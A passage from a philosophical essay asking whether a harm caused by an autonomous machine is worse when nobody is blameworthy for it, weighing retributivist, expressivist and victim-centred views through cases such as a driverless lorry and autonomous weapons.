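Kant seems to have seen punishment this way, at least in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He agreed with Plato that a perfect constitution would make punishment unnecessary, and thought that punishments would become rarer as real states came closer to that ideal. If the island's prison had been empty, the islanders could have sailed at once, with no bloodguilt to fear. (The comparison with machines is imperfect, because people in Kant's ideal state presumably do less harm to each other, whereas the driverless lorry still kills somebody. But what makes the lorry's world worse than Kant's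 is the death.)

Other retributivists reach the same result without claiming that suffering is ever good. Some say only that there is a duty to punish the guilty, which nobody neglects when nobody is guilty. Herbert Morris argued that criminals gain an unfair advantage by abandoning the self-restraint that everyone else accepts, and that punishment takes the advantage away. The lorry's engineers accepted the restraint and gained no such advantage. Leora Dahan Katz argues that people who carry on as before with a wrongdoer acquiesce in the wrong, much as a bystander does wrong by letting someone drown. If nobody did wrong, carrying on as before is not acquiescence.

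One argument against autonomous weapons seems to show that retributive justice can fail even when nobody is guilty. The philosopher Zac Cogley presents it, without accepting it, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient. On this argument, war is so serious that it is unjust not to punish agents who commit grave wrongs in it. If armies use autonomous robots, no one will deserve punishment for the harm the robots do, so it is unjust to use them.

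The argument depends on an ambiguity about what the injustice is. If it is the failure to punish an agent who deserves it, then robots cause no injustice, because according to the second step there is no such agent. If instead it is unjust for any grave harm to go unpunished, the argument works but is no longer retributivist, because it implies that there should be punishment even where nobody deserves any, which retributivists forbid. Cogley mentions that medieval courts executed pigs for murder, found locusts guilty of destroying crops and sentenced a rooster to death for laying an egg. If harm by itself required punishment, it would be hard to say what those courts got wrong.

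### The retribution gap

Danaher thinks that a problem remains even if everyone gets what they deserve. His *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) starts from the psychological claim that when an agent causes a harm, people look for someone to blame and punish, either the agent itself or someone responsible for it. As people use more robots, robots will cause more harm, and people will want to blame the robots or their makers. But usually neither will be a fitting target, leaving a retribution gap.

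Danaher supports the first step with evidence that punishment occurs in every known human society, and that people in experiments punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also relies on the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people punish in proportion to how wrong an act was and how blameworthy the offender is. People who say they favour deterrence often follow these retributive criteria in practice.

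Danaher argues that neither the robots nor their makers will be fitting targets of retributive blame. Such blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and robots probably lack the mental states involved. For the makers, he adapts Matthias's argument that nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does. If the makers are partly to blame, a large team will share that blame, and the total may fall far short of the harm, much as in Pettit's reading of the ferry disaster.

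This shortfall is not unmet desert either, because retributivists match punishment to a person's culpability. Some also think a culpable person deserves more punishment when her act kills someone than when, by luck, it doesn't, but the harm then increases what someone already at fault deserves. Ten engineers who were each slightly careless may each deserve a reprimand. If each gets one, they have what they deserve, even if the victim's family thinks ten reprimands are a poor response to a death.

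Danaher considers the retributivist objection that in these cases "Nobody who deserves punishment is going unpunished", and he agrees that this is what matters to a retributivist. He says that he is not objecting to autonomous robots, and that the gap is a mismatch between what people want and what retributive theory permits.

A frustrated wish might still be bad in itself. But the wish to punish usually depends on a belief that somebody did wrong. A man who thinks a thief took his wallet wants the thief caught. If he learns that it fell down a drain, he still wants his wallet back, but it would be odd to say that the absence of a thief is a further misfortune for him. If he goes on wanting to punish someone, we would expect the feeling to pass and would not think he had been deprived of anything. Grief and anger after a death are far more serious and may last for years. That suffering is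 part of the harm, but it doesn't follow that the death would have been less bad if someone had been guilty of it.

Danaher argues that the gap could have three practical consequences. The first is scapegoating. If people badly want someone to punish, courts may stretch the law to punish engineers who did nothing wrong, or companies may design robots to attract the blame. The second is loss of respect for the law. Some legal theorists argue that people stop trusting a legal system that departs too far from their sense of who deserves what, and may take justice into their own hands. The third is that opponents of retributivism get a chance to persuade the public, which is a danger only if retributivism is true. All three depend on how people react, so a consequentialist can count them without claiming that the lack of anyone to blame is bad in itself.

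One way to ensure that someone can be punished is for a company's senior managers to accept command responsibility for whatever its robots do, as military commanders do for their troops. Danaher thinks this might fill the gap but worries that it would be unjust. An American military tribunal sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' war crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Many people think that the verdict punished him for something he didn't do. In the numbers used above, punishing a careful manager adds −5 for her suffering and nothing for the fit between wrongdoing and punishment, so it lowers the value of the blameless world from 0 to −5. A retributivist would also consider it a serious injustice.

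### Whom people hold responsible

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people react to such cases. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after removing those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. The story followed Sparrow's example of a war crime by an autonomous weapon. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but its pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. In half the versions the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and in the others it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Each participant read one randomly chosen version, then rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general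 were for the deaths.

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whoever flew the plane, but they held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods. The difference in Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the answers, was 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. A d of 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. Even so, participants did not find it absurd to hold a machine morally responsible. Their average rating for EMEX2 was significantly above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan.

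Participants rated the general as more responsible when he had sent the machine than when he had sent Woods, with differences of 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 in the three countries. But they still rated him as less responsible than Woods was for flying the plane. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, the average was almost the same in both cases. In their 2023 draft, the overall difference was 0.16, which was not statistically significant, and they calculated that the study had a better than 99% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

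Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's hypothesis seems to be correct. They argue that if people agreed with the philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps, the ratings for the general and the machine would have been at the bottom of the scale. The results show that people still assign responsibility when a machine makes the decision, and share it between the machine and the person who sent it. But nobody asked the participants whether they wanted anyone punished or felt that something was missing. If anything, they readily found someone to hold responsible. The 2023 draft also notes that the evidence for innate retributivism is mixed, and that a theory of punishment need not apply to blame.

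Kneer and Christen's study is also limited because it used one story, always asked the questions in the same order, and covered three countries that are all rich, industrialised democracies. Participants may have thought that EMEX2 could understand what it was doing, or that a general who lets a machine choose its targets takes an unacceptable risk. If the general did take such a risk, they were right to call him blameworthy.

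The results make the danger of scapegoating more credible. If people readily hold a machine responsible, a firm that skimped on testing can encourage them to do so and escape punishment, which would be bad by any retributivist's standards. But no survey of this kind can show who deserves what. Even if every participant had given EMEX2 the top rating, it would still be unable to recognise moral reasons. The study also does not bear on the intrinsic-cost claim, because agreeing that someone is responsible for a death is different from thinking that the death would be worse if no one were.

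### Anger as evidence

Danaher treats people's wish to punish largely as a fact that societies will have to manage. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, asks whether the wish gives anyone a reason to punish. He adapts an argument by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman about the evolution of anger. Angry people feel that punishing an offender is worth doing whatever the consequences. But anger evolved because of its effects, such as deterring others from attacking or cheating. People would therefore have this feeling whether or not punishment had any value apart from its consequences, so the feeling is no evidence that it does.

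The argument is meant to remove one source of support for retributivism, not to show that it is false. Similarly, if a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading is no reason to think that the room is at 20 degrees, although it may be. Evolution doesn't discredit every human faculty. Eyesight evolved because seeing accurately was useful, but anger could deter cheats without being accurate about value. Kraaijeveld accepts that retribution might be justified in some other way. But if the argument succeeds, Michael Moore's theory would lose much of its support, because it rests heavily on people's intuitions about cases.

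One could reply that Wiegman's argument proves too much. Natural selection probably also favoured people who felt that their children's welfare mattered for its own sake, but few of us would conclude that we have no evidence that it does. This dispute matters little here, because even if retributive intuitions are reliable, they concern people who have done wrong. Kraaijeveld himself remarks that retribution, as Danaher defines it, has no target when there is no moral agent to punish.

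Kraaijeveld gives an example of what can happen when people act on the wish for retribution anyway. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. People in a city near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans, slashed their tyres and braked sharply in front of them. The vans belonged to Waymo, a different company, and had different backup drivers. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure the attackers wanted retribution, but if they did, they chose targets with no connection to the death. It is also far from clear that the death was blameless, since Uber had put a test driver in the car to take over when necessary.

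He concludes that people have a duty to control these intuitions, and borrows a technique from research on unconscious bias. A person can rehearse a plan such as "if I learn that a robot has caused harm and can't find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is not the right response", until the thought comes automatically. This could go wrong if people stop looking for the manager who hid the brake test. Kneer and Christen similarly worry that people who get used to retribution gaps may stop wanting to punish even when somebody is at fault. The plan is safe only if the person has first seriously tried to find out whether anyone was at fault.

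### Punishing the machine

Cogley proposes the opposite solution: building machines that deserve punishment. He argues that any robot able to work among people, including soldiers, will have to learn from criticism, because no fixed set of rules could prepare it for everything people do. Since it will sometimes make mistakes, it will need a state that represents what it did as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and leads it to revise its judgements. Cogley calls this state "machine guilt". The robot would not have to feel anything, and it might grasp only the moral considerations in its own field, such as the difference between combatants and civilians.

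On Cogley's account, a person deserves blame when blaming her can serve its proper functions, which include marking an action as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge the fault. A robot with machine guilt could do wrong and acknowledge it, so Cogley thinks it could deserve blame. He grants that nothing counts as punishment unless it harms someone, and uses "punishment*" for the nearest equivalent, disabling or destroying the robot in a way that expresses condemnation. This could teach the robot and others not to repeat the act, and help restore trust. If harming human offenders is only a means to such ends, it is an advantage that robots can learn without being harmed. If people want to punish because they enjoy hurting offenders, Cogley thinks the fault lies with that desire.

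A retributivist would say that Cogley has left out the main reason for punishing. His reasons for punishing robots, such as education and deterrence, are mostly ones that a consequentialist could accept. He even suggests that engineers might design a robot to correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong, so there would be no need to punish it. Robert Nozick distinguished revenge, which involves pleasure in another person's suffering, from retribution, which involves at most pleasure at justice being done. Someone can think that the manager in the world with impunity should go to prison without enjoying the thought of her there.

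If Cogley is right that such robots would be blameworthy, the intrinsic-cost claim would not apply to the harms they culpably cause. But on Berman's second reading of Michael Moore, the wrongdoer's suffering is what is good, and Cogley's robot cannot suffer. A retributivist of this kind would have to say that a robot that deliberately killed a pedestrian could never get what it deserved. The driverless lorry that misread glare and road markings cannot suffer either, but it did nothing to deserve suffering.

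## Expressivism and respect for the person harmed

Expressivists think the point of blaming or punishing a wrongdoer is what people communicate by doing it, whereas retributivists focus on what she deserves. On the expressivist view, a court that imprisons the manager who hid the failed brake test tells her, the pedestrian's family and everyone else that she did wrong and that the pedestrian mattered. When nobody is blameworthy for a death, a court has no one to convict, and the victim may seem to miss out on recognition that other victims get.

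### What punishment expresses

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg set out the idea in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965). He distinguished punishments from mere penalties, such as parking tickets and disqualifications. A motorist might pay the same sum for a parking offence as for a minor assault, but only the second fine expresses resentment and condemnation. Feinberg thought harsh treatment expresses condemnation by convention, as black clothes express mourning. A society could in principle condemn people just as seriously in a solemn public ceremony, without locking them up.

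One of Feinberg's examples shows what condemning an act can achieve. A military pilot from one country fires on another country's plane over international waters. The second country will probably demand that the first punish him, because punishment is a well-understood way of disowning what he did. If his government does not punish him, the second country has reason to think that it approves.

The philosopher Jean Hampton explained why victims have a particular stake in this. In *Correcting Harms versus Righting Wrongs* (1992), she argued that a wrongdoer both causes damage and treats the victim as worth less than he is. The manager who hides a brake test acts as though a pedestrian's safety matters less than a delivery date. By punishing her, people deny that she ranks above her victim and correct what she implied about his worth, which he never lost.

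Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, prefers to speak of communication, which requires someone who can understand the message and respond. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), he describes punishment as an attempt to get offenders to recognise that they did wrong, repent, and repair their relations with the people they wronged.

### Silence after a harm

An expressivist might object that failing to blame anyone for a death insults the victim. This is convincing when somebody is blameworthy. If prosecutors know what the manager did and let the matter drop, they behave as though it were acceptable for her to value the pedestrian's life so little. But that is an objection to letting blameworthy people off, so it doesn't apply when no one is blameworthy.

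In the lorry case, where everyone took due care, there is no such insult to correct. The pedestrian suffered a terrible harm, but none of the engineers, testers or users acted as though his life counted for little. If the pilot's gun went off because of an unforeseeable electrical fault, his government can disown the shooting by explaining the fault and paying for the damage. Punishing him would convey something false about him. Feinberg raised a version of this worry about strict liability, which allows courts to convict people who were not at fault. When the sentence is prison, the court condemns someone who has done nothing to deserve it.

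The family may still feel that nobody cares, but people can express that a victim mattered without condemning anyone. They can hold a public inquiry, put up a memorial, or pay an engineer to spend months finding out why glare made the software fail. A memorial to earthquake victims is no less sincere because nobody caused the earthquake. The family may be entitled to some of these responses whether or not anyone is to blame.

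### Choosing a procedure in which nobody will answer

A more promising objection concerns what people express before any harm occurs. Suppose a city can choose between lorries with drivers and lorries without, and knows that nobody will be responsible for particular manoeuvres of the driverless ones. According to the objection, by choosing the driverless lorries the city tells everyone who uses its roads that their deaths are not important enough for anyone to answer for. The city would send this message even if the lorries never hit anyone.

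Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes an objection of this kind to autonomous weapons. He claims that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths, especially those of civilians. He calls this "a minimal expression of respect due to our enemy", and says that an army that fails to meet the condition treats its enemies like vermin. He argues that no one could fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, so using one would be unethical.

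Sparrow requires that someone have to answer for the decision to kill, not that anyone be blameworthy. A soldier who lawfully shoots an enemy soldier is responsible for the death, but the rules of war give nobody grounds to blame him. So the argument supports at most the narrow version of the intrinsic-cost claim, on which the moral cost is the lack of an accountable decision-maker.

Sparrow treats isolated accidents differently. Sometimes no one could justly be held responsible for a particular death, and he counts this as a regrettable but inevitable failure to live up to the principles of justice in war. He thinks it is a reason not to use a weapon only if the weapon typically leaves no one responsible. One of his examples is the anti-personnel mine, which kills whoever steps on it. Nobody takes responsibility for who that is, and he thinks an army that uses mines implies that it doesn't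 matter who dies. His remark about accidents comes close to saying that a blameless death is bad in itself, but he gives no separate argument for that. He argues from how little the people who choose such a weapon seem to care about those it will kill.

Sparrow's wording also leaves open two ways of showing respect, since someone must "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". A general could accept responsibility by promising publicly to answer for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish officers for things they could not control, and he may be right. But a general who made this promise, knowing the risks, would hardly be treating the enemy as vermin. If respect is what matters, her promise may be enough, even though she would not be blameworthy for a mistake she had no way to prevent.

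### Who does the killing

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, relies less on responsibility. He tries to explain why many people think there is something wrong with robots killing people even when it is clear who is responsible. He starts from Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre", which argued that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject". A soldier who shoots an enemy combatant can meet this requirement, because he attacks the man for something about him, namely that he is fighting. The two have a relationship, though a hostile one. Sparrow says that when a robot selects the target, in some fundamental sense no one decides whether that person should live or die.

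So far, the argument does not depend on anyone's customs. If killing without a relationship between persons is wrong, a killing with no person on one side is wrong whatever people think of robots. But Sparrow sees that the argument works only if the robot does the killing. Unless the robot is a moral agent, we might equally call it a tool that an officer uses to kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile from 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who will die. Someone who lays a mine cannot know, because it isn't yet settled who will step on it. If these people can have the right relationship with those they kill, it is unclear why an officer who launches a robot cannot.

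Sparrow doesn't find the comparison wholly reassuring, because it might make people think worse of mines, and because advocates who praise autonomous weapons for making complex decisions can't easily also call them mere tools. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that saying weapons make decisions misuses the term. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's work, replies that machines change the role of human decision-makers even if they don't decide as humans do. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* draws the line at the decision to kill, and holds that people who make that decision themselves, even on a machine's advice, still respect the person affected. Sparrow's earlier paper was less confident about this, because a fighter pilot may make the final decision and still rely on a computer to tell friend from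 foe.

Treating the robot as the killer raises a further difficulty. A landslide that kills a hiker shows him no disrespect, because it has no attitude towards him. Unless the robot has attitudes that matter morally, which Sparrow doubts, the dead soldier's complaint must be against the people who sent it. So we need the officer to explain the disrespect, even though the argument started from the idea that nobody stood in a relationship to the victim.

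### Respect and convention

Sparrow accepts that at least some planned weapons would carry out the intentions of the officers who launch them. In those cases, he argues, the officer shows disrespect by killing with a robot. He relies here on convention, meaning shared social understandings rather than formal rules, which partly determines what counts as treating a prisoner humanely or desecrating a corpse. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, but people regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow thinks the duty to respect the dead is much less open to revision than ideas about which acts violate it.

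According to Sparrow, most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect for the value of a human life. Defenders of these weapons point out that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a robot or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow answers that an officer who sends a robot is using the whole robot as her weapon, so she can insult the people she kills even though the missile is ordinary.

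The evidence that people share this understanding is thin. Sparrow cites an opinion survey that found high levels of hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and he thinks disrespect is the most plausible explanation. But the people surveyed may have feared that the robots would malfunction or make wars more likely. Kneer and Christen found that people thought the bombing about equally wrong whether or not a machine flew the plane. This is weak evidence against Sparrow's reading, because participants who saw the machine as an added insult might have judged its attack more harshly. But they were rating the bombing, and might have answered differently about the general's choice to send a machine.

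The public's unease may also have little to do with whether anyone is responsible. In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), Sparrow mentions that police had recently killed someone with an explosive charge on a bomb-disposal robot. He says people were "really discomfited", even though the robot was not autonomous and it was clear who had used it.

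Sparrow's argument may show that some ways of killing are insulting, but it doesn't establish the intrinsic-cost claim, that a death is worse when no one is blameworthy for it. When he treats the robot as a tool, he assumes that an officer launches it and is responsible for doing so. If she shows contempt for the enemy, she wrongs him, just as a soldier who mutilates a corpse wrongs the dead man.

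Sparrow has returned to the subject in the same journal with *Robots and Respect Revisited*. It is probably one of the essays that Ethics & International Affairs (2026) commissioned for its fortieth volume, in which its most cited contributors revisit their subjects, including AI in warfare. The subtitle, "From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations", marks a move from single weapons to whole operations, which could matter to the argument. It is easy to say that an officer kills with a robot when she launches it at a place and time she chose. If software also planned the operation and set the time of attack, there might be no such officer, and Sparrow's original thought that no one decides who lives or dies would be harder to dismiss.

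### Insults and lives

Königs replies that the message people send by using such machines matters little compared with a life. If an army expected to kill thirty civilians with robots and fifty with soldiers, it would need a very good reason to send the soldiers, and avoiding an insult does not seem good enough. He grants that the insult is bad but denies that it could be decisive.

Königs also argues that people can show respect in other ways. Sparrow could answer that respect shown in one way does not cancel an insult, since returning a dead soldier's belongings to his family does not make it respectful to mutilate his body. But Königs's reply works well against Sparrow's 2007 argument, in which the insult is that nobody cares enough to answer for the death. An army that tested a weapon for years, published its errors and named a general to deal with complaints would have given good evidence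 that somebody cared.

Königs's remaining reply is that conventions can change. Sparrow agrees, and says in the interview that people may one day see nothing disrespectful in sending a robot to kill. The interviewer points out that in 1922 people were still debating whether to ban submarines. But people are still bound by a convention that could change, just as a word can be an insult today even if it will be harmless in fifty years.

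Because conventions can change, people can choose which one to encourage. Sparrow wants to strengthen the present hostility to killer robots, and compares it with the public horror that led to bans on poison gas. But soldiers and their families had seen what gas did to its victims, which was a reason to condemn it whatever the custom. Sparrow objects to the use of robots rather than to their effects. If his only reason for the convention is the convention itself, the prospect of fewer civilian deaths is a reason to change it.

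Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a response to Sparrow, deny that autonomous weapons differ morally from the weapons that armies already accept. They add that if an army could permissibly send ordinary soldiers but expects to kill fewer civilians by sending robots, sending the robots is consistent with respect as people intuitively understand it. One could go further and say that respect requires sending them. Civilians might reasonably feel that an army had shown them very little respect if it put them in greater danger to avoid an insulting gesture.

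Sparrow's 2016 argument is about what armies owe enemy soldiers, whereas Jenkins and Purves appeal to the lives of civilians, so the two sides are partly talking about different people. An army might protect a town's residents in a way that insults the town's defenders. But Sparrow's defence is weaker when applied to civilians. He imagines people in Sudan who would rather face robots than poorly trained soldiers, and argues that their preference doesn't justify sending robots, because the army has in effect threatened them with something worse. He is right that they haven't freely agreed to either, but their preference is still some evidence of which treatment they would find more acceptable.

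Sparrow also thinks an army should aim for perfection in sparing civilians. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. That shows killing two may still be wrong, but not that an army would be more respectful if it chose the method that kills three.

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves, though he doesn't think the usual explanations work. One is that these weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but an army can keep civilians away from mines by marking and fencing the field. Another is that they cause exceptional suffering, but accepted weapons cause terrible suffering too. He admits that only the most hard-line opponents of consequentialism would rule out an act however many lives were at stake. More precisely, he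 holds that using an evil weapon is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives".

In the interview, which came out before the rejoinder, Sparrow defends the principle behind this by arguing that firebombing the enemy's kindergarten would be wrong even if it shortened the war and saved lives overall. He warns that anyone who counts only consequences can justify any weapon by imagining good enough results. The warning is fair, but the example supports the case against robots less than it seems to, because the wrongness of burning children doesn't depend on custom. By Sparrow's own account, the disrespect in sending an officer's robot largely does, so the moral tragedy he describes could disappear if people changed their minds. That makes it a different kind of wrong from killing children.

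### Whether the cost is intrinsic

In some countries, showing someone the sole of your shoe is rude. Insulting a guest may be bad in itself, but showing a sole isn't, because elsewhere the gesture means nothing. Likewise, contempt for other people may be bad in itself, and in a society where people understand the use of autonomous weapons as contempt, armies have a pro tanto reason not to use them. This reason need not depend on effects such as weaker deterrence or lost trust, so a consequentialist who counts only well-being will not count it. But it does depend on what people take the practice to mean, whereas the intrinsic-cost claim is that having no one to blame is bad whatever people take it to mean.

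Some contempt doesn't depend on convention. A firm that put an untested lorry on the road would show contempt for pedestrians in any society, but then somebody at the firm would be to blame for the deaths. In the case where everyone took due care, people thought hard about the pedestrian's safety. If they insulted him anyway, the insult depended on convention, as when a traveller insults her hosts by breaking a custom.

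A defender could insist, with Nagel, that people owe it to each other to have a person decide, and that careful preparation is no substitute. She would have to accept that armies also do wrong by using mines and perhaps cruise missiles, and she may be happy to. But Nagel's principle is about what people do to each other intentionally. It might apply to a soldier whom a robot selects and kills, though nobody intended to do anything to the pedestrian the lorry ran over.

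## What victims are owed

On a victim-centred view of accountability, a wrongdoer owes something to the particular person she harmed. The manager who hid the failed brake test must answer to the pedestrian's family, and a judge or a newspaper reader can't release her from that. This suggests another defence of the intrinsic-cost claim. If victims are owed accountability, a family with nobody to hold to account may have lost something, even if the roads are as safe as before and nobody else minds.

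### Resentment, standing and repair

The view starts from Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). People expect a degree of good will from each other, and they resent those who fail to show it. If a man steps on a woman's hand, it may hurt as much when he stumbled as when he did it out of contempt, but she will resent only the contempt. Onlookers may feel indignant on her behalf, and the man may feel guilty. Tannenbaum's *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame* (2018) treats resentment, indignation and guilt as forms of blame. Oimann and Tollon think the significance of these attitudes is still a key question in the debate about responsibility gaps.

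Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) is about who may demand what from whom. Someone who is standing on another person's foot has a reason to move because pain is bad, and anyone could point this out to him. Darwall thinks the other person's standing to demand that he get off her foot gives him a further reason. If he refuses, she can demand an apology and may later forgive him, while a passer-by can be indignant but is not in a position to forgive him.

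Margaret Urban Walker's *Moral Repair* (2006) is about what should happen after a wrong. People can live together only if they trust each other to keep to shared standards, and a serious wrong can destroy the victim's trust in the wrongdoer and in everyone who stood by. Repair means restoring that trust, mainly by getting wrongdoers to admit what they did and make amends. Walker thinks the community has to help, especially if the wrongdoer refuses or has disappeared, for instance by confirming that the victim was right to complain.

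Walker, whose subtitle is "Reconstructing Moral Relations after Wrongdoing", starts from cases in which one person has failed to treat another as she should, and so do Strawson and Darwall. Their ideas may not carry over to a death that was nobody's fault. Whether they do depends on what victims want from accountability and whether only a blameworthy person can provide it.

### What a victim may lose

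The pedestrian's family may want someone to resent, an apology, an explanation, compensation, and an assurance that the lorry won't kill anyone else in the same way.

Of the items on this list, only someone to resent plainly requires a blameworthy person. Tannenbaum holds that an emotion is justified only if it is reasonable to hold the belief that goes with it. New parents may be terrified when someone else holds their baby, and we can understand their fear without thinking that the baby is in danger. Resentment goes with the belief that somebody did wrong. Once the family know that the engineers took due care, their resentment may be understandable, but it isn't justified.

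Victims also have nobody to forgive when no one is blameworthy, and this can matter a great deal to them. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, mention Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered under apartheid. She told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." But there were people for Mhlauli to forgive, even though she didn't know who they were. In the lorry case, nobody has done anything that needs forgiving. Nobody would wish that a friend had betrayed her so that she could forgive him, and it seems just as odd to say that the family are worse off because no engineer wronged them.

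Whether victims are owed an apology is less clear, because an apology usually admits fault, and careful engineers can't honestly do that. But Tannenbaum argues that people can owe each other repair without being at fault. In one example, Mary has promised to collect her neighbour from the airport. She leaves in plenty of time but forgets an announcement about roadworks, and arrives so late that the neighbour has paid for an expensive taxi. In another, a man carrying a friend's child through a restaurant watches the wet floor so carefully that he bumps the child's head on a low lamp. Tannenbaum thinks that neither did wrong or deserves blame, because reasonable people have such lapses. Yet unlike a bystander, each has something to make up for and someone to make it up to. Tannenbaum extends this to some actions that turn out badly only through luck.

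If that is right, the engineers can owe the family an apology that admits their part in the death and expresses regret. The family may find it hollow, because the engineers, unlike Mary, forgot nothing and can be sorry only for what their work led to. So a blameless harm may deprive victims of the fullest kind of apology, though they could receive that kind only if someone had a fault to confess.

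An explanation requires someone who can answer for the decision, but that person need not be at fault. Rebera and colleagues imagine a business owner whose strong loan application is rejected by her bank's AI system. In one version, the bank sends her a huge data file she doesn't know how to open, and its IT staff can't tell her how particular parts of her application affected the result. In another, the manager invites her in, goes through the application in detail, answers her objections and suggests other ways to borrow. She still doesn't get the loan, and she may still think the bank's criteria unfair, but she can make sense of the decision. The explanation and the manager's respectful treatment can both help her even if no one at the bank did anything wrong.

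Compensation only requires someone liable, such as the haulage firm or its insurer, and a no-fault scheme can pay without identifying anyone who caused the harm. An assurance that it won't happen again requires someone who can change the lorries. If a manager hid a test, the firm can sack her and check its other tests. If nobody made a mistake, the engineers can train the software on glare and road markings and then update every lorry in the fleet, which nobody can do with human drivers. Sometimes the engineers won't be able to find out why the software failed, and then they can't honestly give that assurance. The family would be right to mind, but having someone to blame would not by itself make the software easier to understand.

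### Making sense of a harm

Rebera (2024) argues in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* that the reactive attitudes also help victims understand what has happened to them. People make sense of a harm partly by keeping or dropping their resentment as they learn more about the person who caused it. Suppose a man finds a scratch on his car and is furious with his neighbour. If he learns that the neighbour's child scratched it when she fell off her bicycle, he can let the anger go, but if he learns that the neighbour did it with a key, he has reason to stay angry. Either way, he ends up with a settled view of what happened. Rebera thinks that artificial agents can disrupt this process, which harms victims further.

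After an accident, a driverless lorry can make people angry with it because it behaves enough like a driver, but it has no motives for the victim's family to discover, so nothing they learn gives them a good reason to stay angry or to forgive. Rebera calls the resulting distress "hermeneutic harm", from the word for interpretation, and holds that it can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real. If an inquiry eventually found that a tester had been careless, there would be no gap, but the family might already have spent years not knowing what to feel.

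Rebera and colleagues developed the idea of hermeneutic harm using psychological research on how people cope with distressing events. People compare what happened with their general expectations of how things go. If the two conflict, they revise their understanding of the event or change their expectations. Hermeneutic harm is the pain of being unable to do either for a long time. It is a secondary harm, as trauma after a mugging is secondary to the mugging.

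An explanation is not always enough for the victim. In one example, a self-driving car begins to brake for a man on a crossing, calculates that stopping would probably cause a pile-up behind it, and hits him. He may understand why the car did this, but he expected that nobody would run him down on a crossing as the result of a calculation, and he may be unable to give up that expectation.

This plausibly describes something victims may suffer, but it gives little support to the intrinsic-cost claim. Hermeneutic harm is a kind of pain, so it is an effect, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone is blameworthy. Rebera and colleagues cite research on the families of murder victims in unsolved cases, who were frustrated because the justice system restricted what they could find out. Someone was to blame for those murders. Rebera and colleagues also accept that a person may come to terms with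 a harm by attributing it to bad luck, without blaming anybody.

They also say that the truth of a person's account is secondary, provided that the account is coherent and fits her other beliefs. So a false belief that some engineer was careless might relieve the family's distress as much as a true one would. But the false belief would not make any engineer blameworthy. If the intrinsic-cost claim is true, the cost would therefore remain after the distress had gone, so the two are distinct.

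How often AI causes this distress is an open question. *Hidden Risks* relies on imagined cases and concludes that AI can cause hermeneutic harm and that wider use could make it more common. The case of the lorry that misread an unexpected combination of glare and road markings may be one of the easier ones to come to terms with, because the lorry didn't weigh the pedestrian's life against anything and "a terrible accident" is a fair description.

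### What the blameless driver owes

Williams invented his blameless lorry driver to describe an emotion he called agent-regret. The driver is sorry that a child has died, as anyone would be, but also wishes he had not been the one who killed her. Kiener uses the same case to ask what the driver owes the child's family.

Kiener answers that the driver has what he calls strict moral answerability. A person has it if she caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if she did not neglect that obligation. The driver meets both conditions, because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. A waitress who served him breakfast may have contributed to the accident by delaying him for a minute, but serving breakfast gave her no obligation to guard against collisions, so she has nothing to answer for.

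The family can ask the driver to explain what happened from his side, to describe the precautions he took, and to assure them that he respects other people's rights. His answer may be short, perhaps only that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

Kiener takes the reasoning from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason remains even when someone fails to act on it. If a father meant to take his children to the beach today but couldn't, he has a reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them in some other way. The driver did everything that people could expect of him, but his precautions were meant to keep people from getting hurt, and a child is dead. The next best thing he can do is face her family. If he said that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him,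 he would disrespect them.

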